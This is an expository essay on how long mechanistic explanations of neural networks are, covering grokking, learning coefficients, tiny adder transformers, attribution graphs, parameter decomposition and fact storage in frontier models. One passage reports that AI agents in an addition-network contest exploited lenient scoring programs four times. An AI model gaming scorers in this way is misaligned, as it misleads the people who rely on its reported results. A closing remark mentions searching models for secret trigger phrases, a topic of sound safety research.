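In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on arithmetic modulo 113. For addition, the layers were the same size as in the network above, and the training data contained 20% of the possible pairs, or about 2,550 examples. While the network is only memorising, the natural explanation is a list of the answers to those examples, which takes about 17,000 bits at just under 7 bits per answer. If the network later learns the clock algorithm, what it does can be stated with ten numbers, which take 320 bits at 32 bits each. The first explanation is more than 50 times as long as the second, although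 the network has the same number of parameters in both cases.

DeMoss and colleagues didn't write out either explanation. They measured how far a computer could compress the network at each stage of training:

1. Replace each weight matrix with a simpler one built from fewer patterns, wherever this saves space.
2. Round the remaining numbers to a coarse grid.
3. Check that the loss has changed by less than a fixed tolerance.
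4. Compress the result with bzip2, a standard file compressor, and search for the settings that give the smallest file.

The compressed size rose as the networks memorised their training data, then fell as they generalised. Networks trained without regularisation (penalties or noise that discourage complicated weights) never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high. Running bzip2 on the raw weights showed almost none of this pattern, because random detail left over from the start of training makes up most of the file.

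The main results use a loose tolerance of 1. A loss of 1 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 37%, so the compressed network may be much worse than the original. But the rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances.

The compressed networks were still much longer than the formula, because general-purpose compression removes a lot of noise but doesn't find sines and cosines. DeMoss and colleagues used the compressed sizes to calculate an upper limit on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data, but no network was simple enough for the limit to be useful. A 320-bit description would have reduced the complexity term in that calculation to about 0.26, where a value of 1 guarantees nothing.

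Other measures show a similar pattern. *Less is More* (2025) estimates how many dimensions the activations occupy locally. This number rises early in training, then drops in the runs that grok, but stays mostly flat in two runs that had too little training data to generalise. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports that several measures of complexity fall together, but presents the link to compression in transformers as a hypothesis.

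### How many parameters does a network effectively use?

The local learning coefficient, which Urdshals and Urdshals used to track their sorting network, measures spare capacity more directly. Suppose a network has one parameter, w, and its loss is w². The loss stays below 0.01 when w is within 0.1 of zero, and below 0.0001 when w is within 0.01 of zero. Cutting the allowed loss by a factor of 100 thus shrinks the range of acceptable settings by a factor of 10. With two parameters and a loss of w² + v², the same cut shrinks the acceptable area by a factor of 100. If v has no effect on the loss, the area shrinks only by a factor of 10, as it would if w were the only parameter.

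In general, the volume of acceptable settings shrinks roughly in proportion to (allowed loss)^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. In these three cases λ is ½, 1 and ½, so the effective parameter count, 2λ, is 1, 2 and 1.

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, estimated the learning coefficient for networks that had learned to add and for networks that had memorised a table of random answers. The coefficient grew in proportion to the modulus for addition, and roughly with the square of the modulus for random answers, as the number of table entries does. In the memorising networks with moduli up to 25, it almost equalled the number of memorised examples, apart from a constant offset.

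They also varied the size of the networks that add. The largest had more than three times as many parameters as the smallest, but its coefficient was only slightly higher. The coefficient also didn't depend much on how many separate circles of numbers a network had learned. For the largest modulus, networks with four to seven circles had coefficients within about 10% of one another. If these estimates are right, most of the additional parameters in the larger networks were spare. However, this was a hackathon project on small moduli, and the estimates were about twice the theoretical minimum for a single circuit.

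Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) later reached a different result in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying the more common ReLU. During training, the coefficient peaked and then fell as the networks generalised, much like the compressed size. But its final value grew in proportion to the number of neurons, even though networks of every width learned the task. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the wide networks are not simply small ones with redundant neurons added.

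Their formula for a network with K neurons and modulus p is λ = K(3p − 1)/2, and the effective number of weights is 2λ. With 1,024 neurons and a modulus of 53, the network has 3 × 53 × 1,024 = 162,816 weights, of which 161,792 are effective. Only one weight per neuron is redundant, because scaling a neuron's input weights up and its output weights down to match doesn't change the result.

The measured growth with width is better evidence than the formula's exact values. Cullen and colleagues warn that a trained network can have a lower coefficient than the formula predicts. Their formula for memorising networks, which treats the input weights as frozen, also gives at most about a third of the value predicted for generalising networks. This implies that the coefficient should rise when a network generalises, but the measured coefficient falls.

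The two studies used different networks, so both results could be correct. In any case, a high effective count doesn't imply a long explanation. If a network has 1,000 weights that must all be close to 1, its effective count is 1,000, because an error in any weight raises the loss, but "every weight is 1" explains them all. The coefficient measures how many numbers training had to get right, whereas the length of an explanation also depends on whether a rule connects them.

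### How small can a network that adds be?

People have also tried to remove the spare capacity. In 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644. He then opened a public leaderboard, AdderBoard. By April 2026 it listed a trained network with 62 parameters and a hand-built one with 10. A lookup table for the same task would have 10²⁰ rows.

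Researchers who aren't trying to save parameters use far more. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) uses about 205,000 for adding two 12-digit binary numbers, which only go up to 4,095. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trains a standard small language-model design on addition and simple multiplication:

| Network | Task | How the weights were set | Parameters |
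|---|---|---|---|
| *Shattered Compositionality* | addition and simple multiplication | training | 10.63 million |
| *Certification from Examples* | 12-digit binary addition | training | 205,771 |
| First AdderBoard entries | ten-digit addition | training | 6,080 and 1,644 |
| Smallest trained entry, April 2026 | ten-digit addition | training | 62 |
| Smallest hand-built entry, April 2026 | ten-digit addition | by hand | 10 |

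The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but the networks vary enormously in size. If the largest of them turned out to use the school method of addition (add each column from the right, and carry one when the total reaches ten), the explanation would be about 170,000 times shorter relative to that network than to the 62-parameter one, though the rule would be no more insightful.

Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, reports an even smaller trained network, with 57 parameters, that got all 10,010 test problems right. This result is self-published. He started from a design with 242 parameters, looked for regularities in the trained weights, and built them into the next version:

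- The digits were already placed along an ellipse, and after training its two axes differed by only 0.5%. He replaced the ellipse with a circle, which saved one parameter. The positions of all ten digits now follow from a radius, a starting angle and a step, so 3 parameters do the work of a table of 20.
- One row of the matrix that directs attention had shrunk almost to zero. Removing it saved three parameters.
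- The MLP was writing its corrections into the same part of the vector that the output matrix reads. He made the two steps share a matrix, which saved ten.

*67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* describes how the previous version detects a carry. Attention averages the positions of two digits on the circle, and the height of the average encodes their sum. The MLP then checks whether the sum is at least ten.

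Each of Zarechnev's steps builds a claim about the network's structure into its design. The remaining parameters are the numbers someone must still supply after accepting those claims, which is close to the definition of unexplained dimensionality. The 57 parameters are therefore more like the length of an explanation than the size of an ordinary network. As a network approaches its minimum size, the ratio of the explanation's length to the number of parameters rises towards one or beyond, because the design already contains the insight that would have shortened the explanation.

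For the same reason, the minimum depends on the counting rules. AdderBoard counts a matrix only once if the network uses it in several places, and it doesn't count fixed position encodings. Zarechnev's total would be 67 if it included the four constants that define the positions and the six values fixed at zero. *About the Addition Competition*, from Paradigm, describes a rival contest that counts frozen parameters. Liu (2026) admits in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* that his design "might be a bit cheating" because it fits the task so closely.

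*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that an AI agent has since built a network with 5 parameters that passes AdderBoard's test. It gives the previous record as 10 under strict counting, or a disputed 6. It also reports that the agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times over the whole project, so independent checking would be welcome.

Training probably needs some spare capacity to find a solution at all. Papailiopoulos notes that hand-built networks can be much smaller because training doesn't have to discover them. Zarechnev calculated that his trained network was 1.43 times the size of a hand-built one with 40 parameters, but it is almost six times the size of the hand-built one with 10. Early entrants also saw accuracy drop sharply below about 800 parameters, but better designs and training methods later broke that limit. So the size of the smallest trained network found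 so far may depend more on how people searched than on what the task requires.

### Networks with exact weights

Lindner and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns programs in a small language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. Because the weights are compiled from the program, the program is a correct account of them. But the size of the network depends on how the compiler lays out the program's variables, so the same program could explain a compact network or one that is larger than necessary.

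Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, designed a transformer with 280 parameters that evaluates logical expressions with any depth of nested brackets. They set the weights by hand, apart from an MLP that they trained to reproduce a small truth table. The network applies the same layer repeatedly. Each pass works as follows:

1. Count brackets from both ends of the expression to find the most deeply nested parts.
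2. Within each of those parts, use attention to collect the operator and its inputs in one place.
3. Use the MLP to look up the result.
4. Leave the rest of the expression unchanged, and stop once no brackets remain.

For ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), the first pass reduces both inner brackets to 1, and the second evaluates 1 AND 1, which is 1.

Ito and colleagues prove that this works at any depth. They can prove it because the weights that count brackets are exactly −1, 0 or 1 and the attention weights are exactly 0 or 1, so those parts have no structureless error to bound. The proof relies on rounding steps built into the network, which ordinary transformers don't have.

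Training can also find such solutions. Nine out of ten networks learned the logical task from random starting weights, seeing only expressions with one or two levels of nesting, and then made no errors on 100 expressions at each depth from 3 to 30. Versions of the design with 924 and 4,416 parameters learned arithmetic modulo 10 and ListOps, a task with nested operations such as finding a maximum or a median. The trained networks exactly recovered the hand-set weights for counting brackets, but their attention weights often differed from the hand-set ones, so knowing the algorithm isn't enough to predict all the weights, even in a network this small and exact.

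Larger networks did worse on the same training data. On ListOps, a recursive network with roughly 500 times as many parameters got 67% right at depth 3 and 17% at depth 10. A standard transformer that also reuses its layer was perfect on arithmetic at depth 2 but no better than chance at depth 3. These networks didn't learn the general rule, so an explanation of their weights would have to describe something else. It is therefore risky to assume that a network doesn't use more capacity than a short rule needs.

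### Turning networks into programs

Spare capacity would matter less if a computer could convert any trained network into a short program, but the program might be short because it leaves out how the network works. In Python, `a + b` gives the same answers as every perfect adder described above, from 5 parameters upwards, without showing how any of them computes the sum.

In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tried to recover programs from recurrent networks. They first searched for the smallest network that could learn each task, which removed much of the spare capacity before the analysis. Their method then looked for hidden states that fall on a regular grid, relabelled them as whole numbers or bits, searched for simple formulas for how each state leads to the next, and output the result as Python code.

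The method recovered a working program for 32 of the 62 algorithmic tasks attempted. GPT-4, asked to write programs for the same tasks, solved 30, but failed on 13 of the 32 that the method solved. Recurrent networks could learn all 62 tasks, so for almost half of them the method recovered no working program even though a network could do the task.

A program recovered this way is better evidence about a network than one written from the task description, because its variables correspond to the network's hidden states. It is still only a partial explanation. The formulas summarise which state follows which, but not how the weights produce each transition, so two networks with very different weights could yield the same program. We also can't deduce from the program how the network behaves when its hidden state drifts off the grid.

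Some of the weights in the networks that Ito and colleagues trained can be converted directly into instructions. These weights, which count brackets and direct attention, have exact values. But most of the parameters are in the MLP, which has ordinary trained weights. Even the readable part depends on an architecture that already contains the steps for finding brackets, separating the innermost ones and deciding when to stop, so much of the program was there before training began.

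### Cramped networks may be harder to explain

Removing spare capacity doesn't necessarily make a network easier to understand. Zarechnev's 57-parameter network uses one matrix of ten numbers to prepare the digits for attention, write the MLP's corrections, and help produce the final scores. An earlier version used separate matrices for these steps, and one could describe each matrix by its role. The ten shared numbers have to work for all three roles, so explaining any one number means describing all three roles and the compromise between them.

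Sharing matrices also changed the solution. Before Zarechnev merged two of the matrices, a comparison suggested that they were too different to share, but the smaller network worked with different weights. He reports that it handles carries differently from the larger one. An explanation of the larger network would therefore not have applied to the smaller one, even though both add perfectly.

The same difficulty appeared in less extreme cases. ARC's 22-neuron hand-built network is easier to describe than the 16-neuron trained one, and the least understood part of the Max-of-K transformer is the table that squeezes 64 numbers through vectors of length 32. Spare capacity can therefore lower the ratio both by adding parameters that need no further explanation and by allowing an arrangement that is easier to explain.

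The ratio alone can't separate these two effects. A better test would be to train networks of several widths on one task, explain each until the proofs reach the same bound tightness, and compare the lengths of the explanations. If the explanations stayed the same length as the networks widened, the extra parameters only made the networks larger. If the explanations became shorter, the extra parameters helped make them short. Any explanation of the 10-parameter adder that a person could follow would be longer than its list of weights, but it might still fit on a page.

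## How long are the explanations found so far inside large language models?

Explanations of large language models mostly cover one behaviour at a time, such as adding two numbers or choosing a pronoun. Addition allows the closest comparison with the small networks because there are few enough two-digit sums to test a model on every one, even though language models learn addition from ordinary text.

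### Addition on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models with six to eight billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

In all three, the vector for a number roughly follows a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with four circles. The line rises with the number, and the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Nine functions describe this shape: the number itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each circle. To add 67 and 85, a model can add their angles on each circle, as in the clock algorithm. The circle of 10 then gives a last digit of 2, the circle of 100 gives 52, and the line can be used to distinguish 52 from 152.

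The line alone would be too imprecise. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers along a line fitted to GPT-J's vectors, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80% right.

They then traced the steps through GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. The model represents a and b as helices.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b.
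4. MLPs 19 to 27 and a few attention heads turn that helix into logits.

To measure how much each part matters, they ran the model on one sum, inserted activations from another, and checked how far the logit of the second sum's answer rose. For neurons, they instead replaced all the others with their average values and counted right answers:

| What they kept or inserted | Result |
|---|---|
| The nine-function helix in place of the first number's vector | 86% of the effect of the real vector, at the best layer |
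| 20 of the 448 attention heads | 83.9% of the effect of all heads |
| 11 of the 28 MLPs | 95% of the effect of all MLPs |
| 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total | right answers on 80% of prompts |
| Fitted formulas for those neurons | about 75% of the performance with their real values |

The statement of the algorithm is about as short as the clock's, but the mapping is much longer. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so specifying where the nine functions lie takes 36,864 numbers at each layer. Each neuron's formula has 27 adjustable numbers, so the formulas for all 4,587 neurons have about 124,000. That is about 1/150 of the neurons' 18.8 million input weights, but 12 times the number of entries in a table of the answers. The formulas describe what happens inside the model, so a fairer comparison would be with a table of the neurons' activations, which would have about 46 million entries.

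The formulas describe only the neurons' inputs. The neurons' effects on the logits are also periodic, but simple waves don't fit them well. Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't isolate how the MLPs combine two helices into one. The first explanations of modular addition had the same gap. Nobody can yet derive GPT-J's accuracy from the helix account, so the account is a statement of the algorithm with only a partial mapping to the network.

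The explanation helps account for some of the model's mistakes. When GPT-J answers with a wrong number, that number is off by exactly 10 in more than 70% of cases. The logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the right answer also score well. A failure to carry doesn't seem to be the cause, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry. The periodic logits explain the typical mistake but don't predict which sums the model will get wrong.

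### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had earlier reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied all four arithmetic operations, mainly in Llama3-8B, and found many neurons that each respond to a narrow pattern in the numbers. They call this a "bag of heuristics", and report similar results for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-70B.

One neuron in Llama3-8B is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68 = 158, and it raises the logits of the answers in that range. If a second neuron raised the logits of answers ending in 8, and a third raised the logits of answers that leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 9, then 158 would be the only answer boosted by all three, even though none of them does the subtraction.

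For addition, six attention heads and all the MLPs account for 97% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the right answer on prompts that the model gets right. Multiplication needs 20 heads to reach 90%. About 200 neurons per layer in the later layers' MLPs, or 3,200 in total for each operation, are enough for high performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule.

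They matched rules to neurons loosely. If a rule covered 100 prompts, they took the 100 prompts on which the neuron was most active or contributed most to the answer, and accepted the rule if it covered at least 60 of them. An accepted rule could therefore be wrong for up to 40% of the prompts it covered. The deletion experiments are better evidence. Removing all the neurons matched to a given rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy less on other prompts.

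This explanation is a list of about 2,900 neurons with their rules, and each operation needs its own list because many of the neurons differ between operations. The list doesn't show when the model will fail. On average, prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had more relevant neurons than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. That total depends on the neurons' exact strengths rather than on their rules.

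The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. If a neuron's input follows a wave with a period of 10 that peaks when a + b ends in 7, one researcher could fit it with a cosine and another could record the rule "the result ends in 7". But Nikankin and colleagues consider waves only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for a + b fits Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

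These language models therefore only partly resemble the small networks. Both use circles and add angles, but the small networks' key frequencies vary with their random starting weights, whereas the language models share periods that suit decimal numbers. The small networks' explanations also have no equivalent of the long list of narrow rules.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model reached one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, introduced a way to build such graphs and applied it to an 18-layer language model. It works as follows:

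1. Train a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of features, which are learned units that should each respond to a recognisable kind of input. A feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of several later ones.
2. Run the original model on a prompt and fix the attention weights and the scaling of the vectors at the values they take. As the summary *Paper of the Day* explains, the features then affect one another linearly, so one can add up their separate contributions.
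3. Add error terms for the differences between the substitute's outputs and those of the real MLPs. They restore the original result, but nobody has explained what they contain.
4. Calculate how strongly each feature directly affects the later ones and the output.
5. Prune the features and connections that have little effect on the output.

The finished graph may be small enough to read, but it is only part of an explanation of the model. A reader also needs a description of each feature, and the error terms remain unexplained. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show what information moved between two words but not why the model attended to one of them. Each prompt also needs its own graph, so explaining all 10,000 two-digit sums this way would produce a lookup table of graphs.

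Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. According to Knowledge Atlas, a set of third-party notes on the method, only about 25% of prompts yield satisfying insight, and the graphs are harder to read when a feature's role is to prevent an output.

### Splitting the weights

The substitute could also introduce error, because it might compute the same outputs as the model in a different way. VPD, the method from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoids this by splitting the model's own weights. Earlier versions of the method had not been applied to a full language model. The paper applies VPD to one with four layers and 67 million parameters, about a hundredth of the size of GPT-J.

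VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in the input vector and writes to one direction in the output, so two lists of numbers describe it. Training favours subcomponents that add up to the original matrix, with only a few needed at each position in a text. It should also be possible to switch off the others, fully or partly, in any combination.

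The last condition is strict because subcomponents can cancel each other out. If one adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, switching off both changes nothing, but switching off only one changes the logit, so both belong in the explanation. Without this condition, someone could invent a separate component for every training example that gives the model's output on that example. Like a lookup table, these components would reproduce every output but reveal nothing about the model's weights. VPD therefore searches for the combinations of subcomponents that change the output most when switched off, and trains against them.

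The decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 matter at any one position. Based on the sizes of the matrices, a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers in an attention layer and 3,840 in an MLP, so the full set takes an estimated 15 to 38 million. The matrices themselves contain about 28 million weights, so the full set is not clearly shorter than the weights it describes. The 205 subcomponents for one position take between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or about 1% to 3% of those weights. These figures leave out the embedding matrix, which VPD doesn't split and which holds more than half of the model's parameters.

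The short description also loses much of the model's performance:

| What stays switched on | Loss | Share of the original training needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| The important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only the important ones | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original model had already reached 2.94 after about an eighth of its training. The decomposition is also fragile under a search for harmful combinations. The altered predictions differed from the original ones by 0.83 after 20 steps of search and by 40.2 after 320 steps, on a scale where zero means the predictions are identical.

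One result suggests that the number of subcomponents reflects something about the model. When the researchers varied the available number from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (they used a slightly different threshold for this count). By contrast, transcoders given a larger dictionary of features used nearly all of it, often by splitting one broad feature into several narrow ones. The length of a transcoder-based description therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

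VPD doesn't measure the length of a complete explanation. The researchers say they have no general measure of how simple the computation in one subcomponent is. They also grouped subcomponents into larger components by minimising a description length, but seldom used the groups because the individual subcomponents were usually interpretable.

### Six subcomponents or 150?

Attribution graphs drawn with VPD also cover how attention is allocated among words. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost", and a graph of only six subcomponents seems to explain this. Four carry the information that a princess is female from one word to the next, and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

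The researchers then tested how well this graph and a larger one withstood a search for harmful combinations among the subcomponents left out:

| Subcomponents in the graph | Probability of "her" using only the graph | Probability under the worst combinations found |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but many others affect the model's output, including some that suppress other predictions. The small graph also gives "her" a much higher probability than the model does. Like Nanda and colleagues' formula for modular addition, it therefore omits something that lowers the real network's confidence.

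A nearly identical sentence needs a somewhat different graph. For "The prince lost his crown", the larger graph has 160 subcomponents, which include 95 of the first graph's 150 at the same positions. When the researchers ran the princess sentence using only the six subcomponents from the small prince graph, the model predicted "his". They suspect that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them, which the graph for the princess sentence alone would not have shown.

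They also examined how the model closes an angle bracket in "< u , v >". This is a much easier task than checking a whole string, as Redwood's bracket network does, but the graph has 158 subcomponents. Attention carries information about the open bracket through several layers, and how the second layer finds an opening bracket depends partly on what the first has already passed on. Removing the second layer's attention outputs from the last position lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.02 and raised the probability of other closing brackets, so the model still predicted a bracket but could no longer identify the right kind. Pruning without the strict test left only 14 subcomponents, but this smaller graph again failed when the researchers searched for harmful combinations.

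Even the larger graphs are incomplete explanations. They show how strongly one subcomponent affects another on a particular prompt, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone.

### Training models to be easier to explain

Another approach is to change the network before explaining it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform each of several simple tasks. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with a similar loss on general text. Deleting only the circuit severely reduced performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

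The 16-fold reduction depends on the accuracy required, because the researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections. The comparison also matches the two models' losses without counting any additional size or training the sparse model needed to reach the same loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, describes such models as retaining only "some language modeling capability".

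The shorter circuits explain the sparse model, and a dense model trained on the same text may work differently. The OpenAI researchers tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations at each layer.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. Most weights in a sparse model are zero and need no explanation, but an explanation with a separate entry for each remaining weight still grows in proportion to the number of nonzero weights.

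## Which findings from small networks can be expected to hold for frontier models?

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their time. Nobody has completely explained one, so any forecast of the length of such an explanation has to extrapolate from networks millions of times smaller. Some reasons for expecting short explanations are more likely to hold for frontier models than others.

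### Does training favour reusable structure?

The networks that add modulo 113 replaced a memorised list of answers with a rule that covers every pair of inputs. Larger models might do the same wherever a rule takes up less space than a list.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give a reason to expect this. They trained language models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that the models could store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. They then trained models on ordinary text. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to retain less about individual passages and learn more general patterns.

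Current models are far past that point. One model that Morris and colleagues mention has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of the text. Even if a good compressor shrank the text tenfold, the result would still be about 200 times larger than what the model can store.

Training pushes large models towards shared structure, but that structure need not be simple. Morris and colleagues count something as memorised only if a larger reference model, trained on more data, would not have predicted it equally well. A fact that appears in thousands of documents therefore counts as a general pattern, although it is not a rule.

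Reasoning and other skills do seem to compress. Li (2026) notes in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard benchmarks. The older model evidently had more parameters than those benchmarks required. The newer model is itself a description of how to get the same scores, but it takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and may not work the way the older one does.

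### Can one description cover many components?

In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah describes a family of curve-detecting neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1. His group found such neurons in every vision model it examined. A description of one curve detector presumably covers most of the others once the angle of the curve is changed.

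One integral describes all 512 neurons in the MLP that adds modulo 59, but an explanation that includes each neuron's own settings needs roughly one number for every 37 weights. Even if a model with a trillion parameters could be explained at the same ratio, the explanation would contain about 27 billion numbers.

A much shorter description would need a rule that also determines the individual settings, as the ρ-sets did for some of the group-multiplication networks. It would also help if different models used the same parts. The evidence that they do is mixed. Three language models represent numbers on similar helices, but transformers with the same architecture learned two different ways to sort.

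### Can one method explain many parts?

A long explanation could still take little work to produce if one method worked on every network. Gross and colleagues reused their Max-of-K proofs on networks with different input sizes, and ARC hopes to go further by searching for explanations automatically.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano supports this hope with the history of science. If simulated billiard balls gather on one side of a table, or a search algorithm succeeds far more often than expected, people almost always work out why eventually. He thinks neural networks differ from such systems only in being more complex.

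That is a reasonable argument that explanations exist, but weaker evidence that anyone can find them. Mathematicians mostly explained patterns they had also found by hand, while training finds patterns nobody could have found that way. Even if a computer found and wrote the explanation, it would be just as long.

### The tasks had short algorithms from the start

Researchers chose modular addition, sorting and finding a maximum partly because these tasks have short algorithms. Successful explanations were probably also more likely to be published than failed ones. The short descriptions of algorithms in these papers are therefore weak evidence of how briefly one could describe what networks learn on tasks that weren't selected this way.

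Failures on such tasks are more informative. The rule for finding the second-largest number fits in a sentence, yet nobody has fully explained the 432-parameter network that implements it imperfectly. If a simple rule doesn't guarantee that we can explain a network this small, a much larger network whose task has no simple rule seems likely to be even harder to explain. However, the small network has little spare capacity, which may make it unusually hard to explain.

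A 2022 study of a small language model supports the same conclusion. Researchers examined how the model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left, Tom waved to" with the right name. The rule is simply to choose the person mentioned only once. But Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the circuit the researchers found includes more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of at least 1,536, and the explanation doesn't cover the MLPs.

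A fairer sample would include tasks chosen without regard to whether anyone knows an algorithm for them, and would count every failure. Michaud and colleagues reported their failures to recover programs, but all of their tasks were algorithmic.

### How much space do stored facts take?

Frontier models also store facts that no algorithm could generate, such as the year a university was founded. Li estimates that such a year has about 500 plausible values, so recording it takes about 9 bits. Ten unrelated universities have 500¹⁰ possible lists of founding years, so any description that identifies the right list needs about 90 bits.

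Li tested this distinction between facts and skills with 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. Across 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variance. Newer models did not do measurably better than older ones of the same size, although models have improved at reasoning. This supports the idea that better training can compress skills but not facts. However, the study is a single-author preprint, and its estimate of a model's size can be off by a factor of three in either direction.

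Several studies have estimated how much a language model can store:

- Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, in work first published in 2024, trained models on invented facts. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), they found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter for facts that appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit for facts that appeared 100 times.
- Morris and colleagues, using random sequences, measured an average of 3.51 bits per parameter in models trained at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision.
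- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to an existing model. It reports 2.00 bits per adapter parameter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and treats this as a lower bound.

We can apply these figures to Mistral Large 4, a language model from the French company Mistral. It has one trillion parameters, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Anyone can inspect them, because Mistral released the weights in October 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. If facts filled the model's whole capacity, an explanation that reproduced them all would need at least this much space:

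| Estimate of capacity | Bits per parameter | Least length for one trillion parameters | Share of the weights at 16 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, each seen 100 times | 1 | 125 gigabytes | 6% |
| Invented facts, each seen 1,000 times | 2 | 250 gigabytes | 12.5% |
| Random sequences, 16-bit precision | 3.51 | 439 gigabytes | 22% |

These lengths are upper limits on what the facts could require, because the model also uses its parameters for language and reasoning. Nobody has measured how much of its capacity holds facts. The largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had only 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their figure here is a considerable extrapolation.

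Suppose facts fill only a tenth of the 2-bit capacity. They would still take up 25 gigabytes, which is 1/80 of the size of the weights, or about eight million pages of plain text with 3,000 characters each. The ten-number formula for modular addition is about 1/23,000 of the size of its network. Under this assumption, a description that reproduces every fact in Mistral Large 4 couldn't come close to that ratio, even if describing the rest of the model took no space.

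Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses only 49 billion of its parameters for any one token. This reduces the computation to explain for one token, but probably not the number of facts to explain. In Li's tests, the total parameter count of such models predicted their factual knowledge better than the number used per token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41).

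### Does an explanation have to include the facts?

An explanation could describe how recall works and leave the facts as a table. Li cites research in which MLPs act as key-value memories. The key is a pattern that identifies the subject of a question, and it activates neurons that add the value, which is the answer, to the vector. An account of how a model forms the key, finds the value and uses it in a sentence could be short, however large the table is.

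One could also shorten the table by referring to an encyclopedia. Li argues that a model tends to know the facts that appear often enough on the web, with a cutoff that depends on its size. If such a rule correctly predicted for 90% of facts whether the model knows them, recording the exceptions would take about 0.47 bits per fact, instead of 9 bits for a founding year. The table would also need entries for the model's wrong answers, and the rule wouldn't show where in the weights each fact is stored.

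An explanation of how a model recalls facts might be enough to answer some safety questions. For example, the mechanism that determines whether a model reports the right answer once it has retrieved it is probably the same for every fact, so nobody would have to read the whole table. But if the concern is that the model knows how to make a particular weapon, or that a secret phrase changes its behaviour, someone would have to search the table for that entry, though that could be much easier than explaining every entry.

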